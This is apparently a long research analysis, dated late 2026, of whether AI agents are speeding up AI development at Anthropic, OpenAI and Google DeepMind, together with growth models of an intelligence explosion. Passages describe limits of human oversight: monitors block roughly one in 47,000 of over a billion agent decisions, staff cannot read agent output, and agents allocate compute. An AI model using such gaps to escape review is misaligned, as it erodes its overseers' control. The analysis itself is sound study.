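In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, which the company had used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions. The March poll had a reasonable sample, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share.

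Estimates also differ on how much a fourfold uplift would speed up research as a whole. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or around 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that progress would double if the same people did their work about five times as fast. If so, a true fourfold uplift would already have nearly doubled progress, and it would be a reason to expect full automation much sooner.

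Redwood Research doubts that the uplift was that large. This seems right for March, given how easily people overestimate it. Later models may have changed the answer, since METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### What the companies choose to publish

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and when to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding agents, so reporting that their own engineers get several times as much done helps them advertise those products.

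AI companies have reasons to favour both low and high numbers. In a risk report, a low estimate of uplift supports the conclusion that a model is safe to release. METR objected that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic also has a political reason to show that automation is advancing. It published the 26% figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

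Google's public statements changed within weeks. Its October assessment found no significant acceleration. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company had released four of them in five weeks. Both statements could be true, since the assessment accompanied the first of the four models, and AI can do a lot of the work on a model without making progress faster than its earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu also seems to use the term loosely, for any AI help in building the next AI, and did not claim that the process runs by itself. But a company has different reasons to emphasise AI's contribution in a safety report than in a newspaper interview about a run of successful products.

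Outside checks help only partly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because a detailed account of what speeds up research would be valuable to a competitor. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on the missing evidence. But readers can't check how METR reached those conclusions from the evidence, and METR says that much of what is missing had more than one plausible interpretation.

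Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could check how the company decides that AI "led" a piece of work, which would make the 26% figure much more useful.

### The work that stays with people

At OpenAI, people still set priorities, judge results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted the text its agents produced between January and August into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew, including code for research and infrastructure, which had been the largest in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text.

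That share probably understates the agents' influence on plans, because it counts tokens and planning takes few of them. An agent might write thousands of lines of code to test an idea, then one sentence recommending that the researcher drop it. If the researcher usually follows such recommendations, the agent has made much of the decision.

Customers divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, presumably because they can ask for a larger piece of work at once and see more quickly whether the result is right.

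Anthropic likewise considers research judgement to be people's main remaining advantage, although its models have become better at suggesting the next step in a research session. AI agents at Google DeepMind already control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). An agent that allocates compute has some influence over which ideas are tested.

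People also check the agents' work, but they are running out of time to do it. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, far too many for people to read. Automatic monitors blocked roughly one in every 47,000, or at least 21,000. Monitors can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones, so this is not an error rate.

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Instead of reading it all, employees build tools that show what the agents are doing, and spend time supervising them. Junior technical jobs have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and its hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently than on technical expertise.

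## Measurements of the pace of AI progress

AI does a large share of the work at the leading companies, but their models may not be improving any faster as a result. Agents could be doing jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, or writing code in minutes for researchers who then wait weeks for a training run. To tell whether AI has sped up progress, researchers need a measure of how capable models are, a record of how fast capability rose before agents did much of the work, and a way to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

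METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough measurement so far. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also released measurements, and the three companies' trends look quite different.

### A common scale for benchmarks

A new benchmark is often too hard for current models and, a year or two later, too easy for their successors, so no single benchmark covers a long period of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which also uses internal benchmarks. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, the theory assumes that

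expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a is 0.1, it scores 73% when its capability is 10 points above the difficulty and 98% when it is 40 points above.

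That last model already scores near the maximum, so another 10 points of capability would raise its score by only about one percentage point, which random errors could easily hide. The newest models' positions on the scale therefore depend on a few very hard benchmarks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe how measurement is becoming harder in METR's own tests of public models.

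The scale is also partly a choice. If analysts assume a different spread of task difficulty, the gaps between the best models widen or narrow, and a linear trend can become an accelerating one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team relied on records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

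The records of unreleased models were important because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR could place such a model on the timeline by the day most employees got access. Including these models makes it much harder to argue that progress made one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and had the same pace before and after. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support that account. Including the latest of the unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic report, to about 1.9.

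In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a commentator who redrew METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one was about 15.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, mainly about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no change, so the index alone can't show that progress has sped up much.

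When METR repeated the analysis with models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. The original analysis may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the team said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The conclusion also rests on evidence other than the index, much of it confidential. It applies only to well-specified tasks, but AP (2026) omitted this qualification when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The qualification matters because the agents in the shadow evaluations had the most trouble with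 poorly specified tasks.

METR does not seem to have been trying to get a large number. Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Compute, new training methods or AI

Anthropic might have improved its models faster simply by using more computing power. METR had the company's internal figures on training compute, so it could check whether compute began to grow faster at about the same time as the scores. METR says it is confident that compute growth did not cause the faster improvement.

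Compute was still growing, but it can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before. Since effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, the growth rates of the two add up:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

If compute and efficiency each contributed half of the earlier growth, and the total growth rate doubles while compute grows at its old rate, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the confidential version.

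In the spring, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model scored so well because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. If so, the jump might be temporary. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully rule this out, because it could mean only that compute had not begun to grow faster in general, which is compatible with one unusually large model. dprkay found that a single jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted the scores quite well. But even this fit includes a considerable lasting acceleration.

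METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stresses that this is very uncertain. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged some experiments, and that with AI's help people now try far more. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to informal emoji polls on Slack, in which the company's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

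The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment page begun in 2024. The best models' ECI scores had already begun to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Only OpenAI's progress sped up then. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit a year late.

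This objection is serious because AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to do much research, so they can't have caused the earlier acceleration. A new training method can evidently double the pace without them. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around that time on three of four measures of capability. The exception was a test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

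METR accepts part of this. It thinks that much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had other causes, and that AI has since become the main one. This would require the earlier causes to have faded at about the same time as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, since the gains from a new training method usually shrink, but one lasting change would be a simpler explanation. The shape of the trend could help distinguish the two explanations. A new training method should produce a steeper straight line, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should make the line steeper with each generation. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled the old pace, which would favour AI as the cause, but admits that the pattern could be noise.

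On the published evidence, the acceleration at Anthropic is fairly well supported and the 80% is not.

### The evidence behind the 80%

Cotra notes that the material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Mowshowitz says the analysis of particular bottlenecks is also missing.

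Some of the omitted details are ones a reader would want to check. One Anthropic researcher gave METR their preferred explanation for the faster progress, but the published version replaces it with "redacted non-AI factor". Readers can't tell whether this factor was a better training method, a one-off improvement in data or something else. They therefore can't judge whether METR was right to give it less weight than AI. METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

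Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds. OpenAI took a different view of its own data a few weeks later. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the company's pretraining record would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The cases differ somewhat, because a curve shows how good a company's models are, while an account of the causes might show how to make them better.

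### Anthropic's threshold

How close the true figure is to 2 matters because Anthropic has made a doubled pace a formal threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

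Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because scores on its most concrete tests were near the maximum and no longer reflected improvements.

METR read the private version and found it less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

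METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it.

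Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends partly on how one reads the second condition. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has made progress less than twice as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's own effect at about 1.7 times. Anthropic is therefore probably still below the threshold if the whole doubling has to come from AI, but a doubled pace is enough if AI only has to be a plausible main cause.

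The policy's wording favours Cotra, because it requires only that the attribution be plausible and covers a pace the company expects as well as one it has observed. A company that says it may imminently reach a threshold is close to saying that it expects to. But the first condition depends on an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems of a benchmark index because a model can't reach the maximum score in practice. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is a form of pretraining loss:

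log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69. Its perplexity is e^0.69, or 2, the same as if every prediction were a guess between two equally likely tokens.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of the public models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

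The factor depends on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of four to ten. The sample also contains only OpenAI's code, so the models may have improved more on such code than on other text.

AI is not the most obvious cause of the bend in the line. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go and then quickly trained larger models with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation has to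 be more convincing.

Anthropic's record somewhat supports gw. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. If a slow period came just before the fast one, some of the factor of seven comes from the slow period. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period on the capability index before late 2025, and METR warns that this could exaggerate the company's acceleration.

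Pachocki's forecast also suggests that AI had not yet transformed pretraining. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027.

#### Why OpenAI's index scores did not bend

Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change when the loss began to fall faster, though both should if OpenAI's models were suddenly improving seven times as fast in every way. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this is because a model can improve in two ways. It can get better at predicting text, which lowers the loss, or it can make better use of the tokens it writes while working on a problem, which raises benchmark scores and may hardly affect the loss.

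Kaplan similarly points out that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities while barely changing the loss, as with GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI's flat years from 2024 coincided with its reasoning models. It may have spent those years improving reasoning, then returned to pretraining in 2026. Capability could then have risen steadily throughout, even though its main source changed. METR calls its explanation a hypothesis, but it fits both curves, so the factor of seven is not a reliable measure of the overall speed of AI progress.

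### Google DeepMind's steady index

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's capability index had risen at a steady rate up to then. This fits the company's finding of no significant speed-up. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, not to AI doing the research.

Here AI wrote most of the production code, but progress did not speed up. Code may not have been what limited progress, or AI's help may only have offset a slowdown that would otherwise have happened as new ideas became harder to find. AI could therefore have contributed to a steady trend, but not enough to speed up progress.

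Kavukcuoglu said in late November that self-improvement was a major factor in Google's recent gains, but he gave no figures, so his claim is hard to weigh against this. Google could settle the matter by publishing index scores for the Gemini 4 models released after Argon.

### Why the trends differ

| Company | Measure | Recent pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability index (AECI) | 1.9 times (1.1 to 2.9 across analyses) |
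| Anthropic | AECI analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss on its own code | 7.1 times (4 to 10 across analyses) |
| OpenAI | ECI and METR's capability index | No change when the loss began to fall faster |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Steady |

Much of the disagreement arises because the measurements track different quantities and start from different periods. The factor of seven measures one part of training after two poor years, so it belongs in a separate category. The remaining conflict is between a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic and a steady one at Google.

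Part of this could be a real difference between the companies. Anthropic may have benefited late from reasoning models, as nostalgebraist suggests, or its researchers may hand more of their work to agents. An industry's trend can also speed up when no single company's does. For example, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total grew faster largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. Progress at the frontier of capability can also speed up this way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

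Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress on real work. ECI scores can be extrapolated to estimate the length of task that a model should complete 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found that they were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Employees tend to give better agents vaguer and harder jobs, which would hold the internal figures down. But a gap this large is still a good reason not to assume that a doubled pace on well-specified tasks means a doubled pace on everything.

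The evidence so far suggests that AI has noticeably sped up progress at Anthropic, perhaps by half or more. Nobody appears to have shown the same yet for the other two companies.

### A doubled pace with people present

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it did so while people chose the research directions and judged the results. To see why this matters, let H stand for people's contribution and A for the agents'. Progress might depend on them in either of these ways:

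- progress = H + A
- progress = H × A

H is people's contribution to the pace of progress, and A is the contribution of AI agents. If the pace is H + A, agents do work that could replace people's. When H is 1 and A rises from 0 to 1, the pace doubles from 1 to 2, and without people it would fall back to 1. If the pace is H × A, progress needs both contributions. When H is 1 and A rises from 1 to 2, the pace also doubles from 1 to 2, but without people progress would stop.

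Real research is more complicated than either formula. Every measurement of Anthropic's pace comes from a period when people were present, so the measurements fit both formulas equally well. METR's interviews add a little more information. According to Brinsa, they mostly describe AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. To learn what happens without people, a company would have to let agents run part of its research alone for weeks, with the usual compute, and compare the results with those of its normal teams.

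The company where the pace doubled also kept adding compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, under which faster research labour would barely help unless compute also grew faster. But compute could become the limit later, and some improvements may work only in ever larger training runs. Agents working without people would then depend on a growing supply of chips. The faster progress that METR measured was in models, not in chip design or manufacture.

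## Economic models and expert judgement

Economists use growth models to work out whether progress would keep speeding up or gradually slow down if AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips.

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that steady progress in semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

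### A simple growth model

Let A be the efficiency of a company's software, meaning how much AI work the company gets from each chip. The growth rate of A depends on research labour, L, and on the compute available for experiments, K:

growth rate of A ∝ L^α × K^(1−α) × A^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute. If α is 0.5, quadrupling labour doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that a company can make only once.

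While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company hires. Now suppose that AI does all of it and K stays fixed. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research labour, so L rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(α−β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if α is greater than β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. With β = 0.6, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. This modest change in β determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but nobody can observe β directly.

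Even the accelerating case starts slowly. The growth rate doubles only after software has doubled ten times, a thousandfold improvement. If the first doubling took six months, each later one would be quicker, and A would become infinite after about seven and a half years. Real software would reach some limit before then. The condition α > β therefore determines whether progress speeds up, but not how soon anybody would notice.

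### When labour can't replace compute

In this equation, more labour always helps, however few chips the company has. This may overstate the value of labour when chips are scarce. An agent waiting for a free GPU can plan its next experiment more carefully, but at some point it needs experimental results.

In the extreme case, research goes only as fast as the scarcer of the two inputs allows. Once agents are plentiful and compute is scarce, extra labour does not speed up research, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β). With β = 0.4, each doubling of A would then lower the growth rate by 24% instead of raising it by 7%.

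Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour replaces compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model produced opposite results. In one, labour was a good substitute for compute. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of leading models, the two were complements, so a shortage of one limited the value of the other. Accounting for model size can change the result because, if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a company can buy far more chips and still run no more experiments.

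Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle whether compute is the bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If compute is the bottleneck, doubling the researchers alone should help very little.

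Limited training compute could also slow progress. Past improvements in algorithms have often helped large training runs more than small ones. If this continues, agents could discover an excellent method and gain little from it until the company had more chips. But researchers may have found methods suited to larger runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for other methods, so limited compute may slow progress less than the historical pattern suggests.

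### When one task stays with people

Suppose people keep a share h of the research labour, such as deciding which results to trust, and the company hires nobody new. The exponent on AI labour then falls from α to α(1−h). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, growth still speeds up if h is below 0.2. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 3.5% if h is 0.1, and lowers it by about the same amount if h is 0.3.

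This calculation lets extra AI labour make up for scarce people. Tadepalli's model makes that harder. If AI labour were unlimited on every task that AI can do, and all the staff moved to the remaining tasks, AI could multiply research effort by at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Here h is the share of tasks that still need people, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, the maximum is 10 when σ is 0, as under Amdahl's law, and about 370 when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's value. The limit set by the remaining tasks therefore depends heavily on σ. Jones (2025) similarly finds that the effect of AI on any research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

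AI may also improve only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and agents can improve only the second. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and no further improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. The agents may also reach a natural limit, since a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, as with inference, and less where they take many, as with new model architectures. This fits the experiments in which agents did best when they had a score to work against.

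### When better chips arrive later

So far K has been fixed, but agents might also design better chips. Suppose that each doubling of A eventually leads to chips that provide 32% more compute for experiments, so that K is proportional to A^0.4. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, where the software loop slowed down, the exponent becomes

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) − 0.6 = 0.1

With better chips, each doubling of A now raises the growth rate by 7% instead of lowering it. But this assumes that the new chips arrive at once. If they take two years to design, manufacture and install, roughly as long as Jalapeño took, K depends on the software of two years earlier. Growth would still slow with software improvements alone, so all the acceleration has to come from the chips. In this example, growth speeds up only while the current rate is less than twice the rate two years earlier, so the growth rate can at most double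 every two years.

If the software loop sustains itself, it can speed up without waiting for new chips. Otherwise, its pace depends on how long new chips take to get from design to data centre, and agents could speed it up only by shortening the steps in that process.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws a similar distinction in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), between a feedback loop through software and slower ones through chip technology and chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between research sectors with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, or infinite growth, within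 six years. This suggests that a little automation outside software could matter a great deal, but the simulated economy is simplified and the six years is not a forecast.

AI companies already have a version of the economic loop, since better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for chips. Local politics can hinder this loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

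Most numerical estimates cover improvements in training software but leave out the chip loop. Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed because a software explosion might be over before new chips arrived. Cunningham and colleagues list hardware research among the things they still want to add.

### What the available data imply

Cunningham and colleagues, in a paper first released in July 2026 and revised in September, give this condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

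(return to research) × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better software) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of all research inputs. The researchers assume that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which making software about 2.7 times as efficient corresponds to 6.5 points. To reach the threshold, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

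The estimate of the actual figure spreads the roughly fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point. On these numbers, the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

The 9% could easily be too high or too low. Staff probably overestimated their uplift, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true average may be lower. But it is an average over more than a year, and the models became much more useful in that time, so the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones.

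The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper lists another estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to 7%, and the loop would sustain itself. The paper also assumes that research inputs still grow at their old rate, although OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In an accompanying note, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out. That seems right, since replacing one published estimate with another reverses the result.

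A return of 1 is also a problem for the simple model. It corresponds to β = 1, and α can't be greater than 1. The loop could then sustain itself only if AI labour grew faster than A. That could happen because better models do more than add copies of the old ones. For example, a model that can find a bug in the training method may be worth more than any number of models that can't.

Standard growth models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. This implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead uses two quantities: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks AI can't do limit progress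 if only efficiency improves, and the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

An explosion requires each of the two returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using the growth in METR's time horizons, and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, which is more a sign of how uncertain the estimates are than a forecast. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely.

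Forethought's models start at the point where AI can already do all of AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in March 2025 that the feedback from AI improving AI could then overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Their range for the return to research, from 0.4 to 3.6, covers everything from feedback that dies out to feedback that speeds up very fast. The percentages are a careful summary of what Davidson and Houlden believe, and much of the evidence for them comes from research that people did.

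### How much labour is AI already doing?

Cotra works backwards from METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers. The argument has three steps:

1. A doubled pace without faster growth in compute implies that algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
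2. Algorithms improve through both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, α is 0.5, and research labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the labour multiplier has to keep rising, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10.

Cotra compares a multiplier of 10 to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work.

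The answer depends heavily on α. If companies divide their spending sensibly, α should roughly equal labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With α = 1/3, Cotra's second step would give 8 to 27 times instead of 4 to 9. Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take a 40-fold uplift corresponds to an α between about 0.2 and 0.3. Redwood Research's guess of fivefold is within Cotra's original range.

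A small α makes Cotra's multiplier larger, but it also makes the loop less likely to sustain itself, because each further increase in AI labour produces less progress. A very high estimate of uplift is therefore not straightforward evidence that an explosion is near.

Cotra also assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, which METR's published evidence doesn't establish, and that the supply of compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If agents waste fewer experiments, some of the gain would come from better use of compute, and the labour multiplier could be smaller. Cotra is surprised by how closely the estimate matches the 12-fold uplift in Anthropic's informal staff polls. The match is mildly reassuring, but both figures are so uncertain that it could be a coincidence.

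According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation that assumes the acceleration compounds would predict superintelligence within a year. In the simple model, the acceleration would compound only if α stayed above β and no other shortage appeared.

### What divided the CSET workshop

Experts at CSET's workshop in July 2025 had already disagreed about these uncertainties. The closed meeting lasted a day and a half and included people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants included Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a co-author of the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts slower change.

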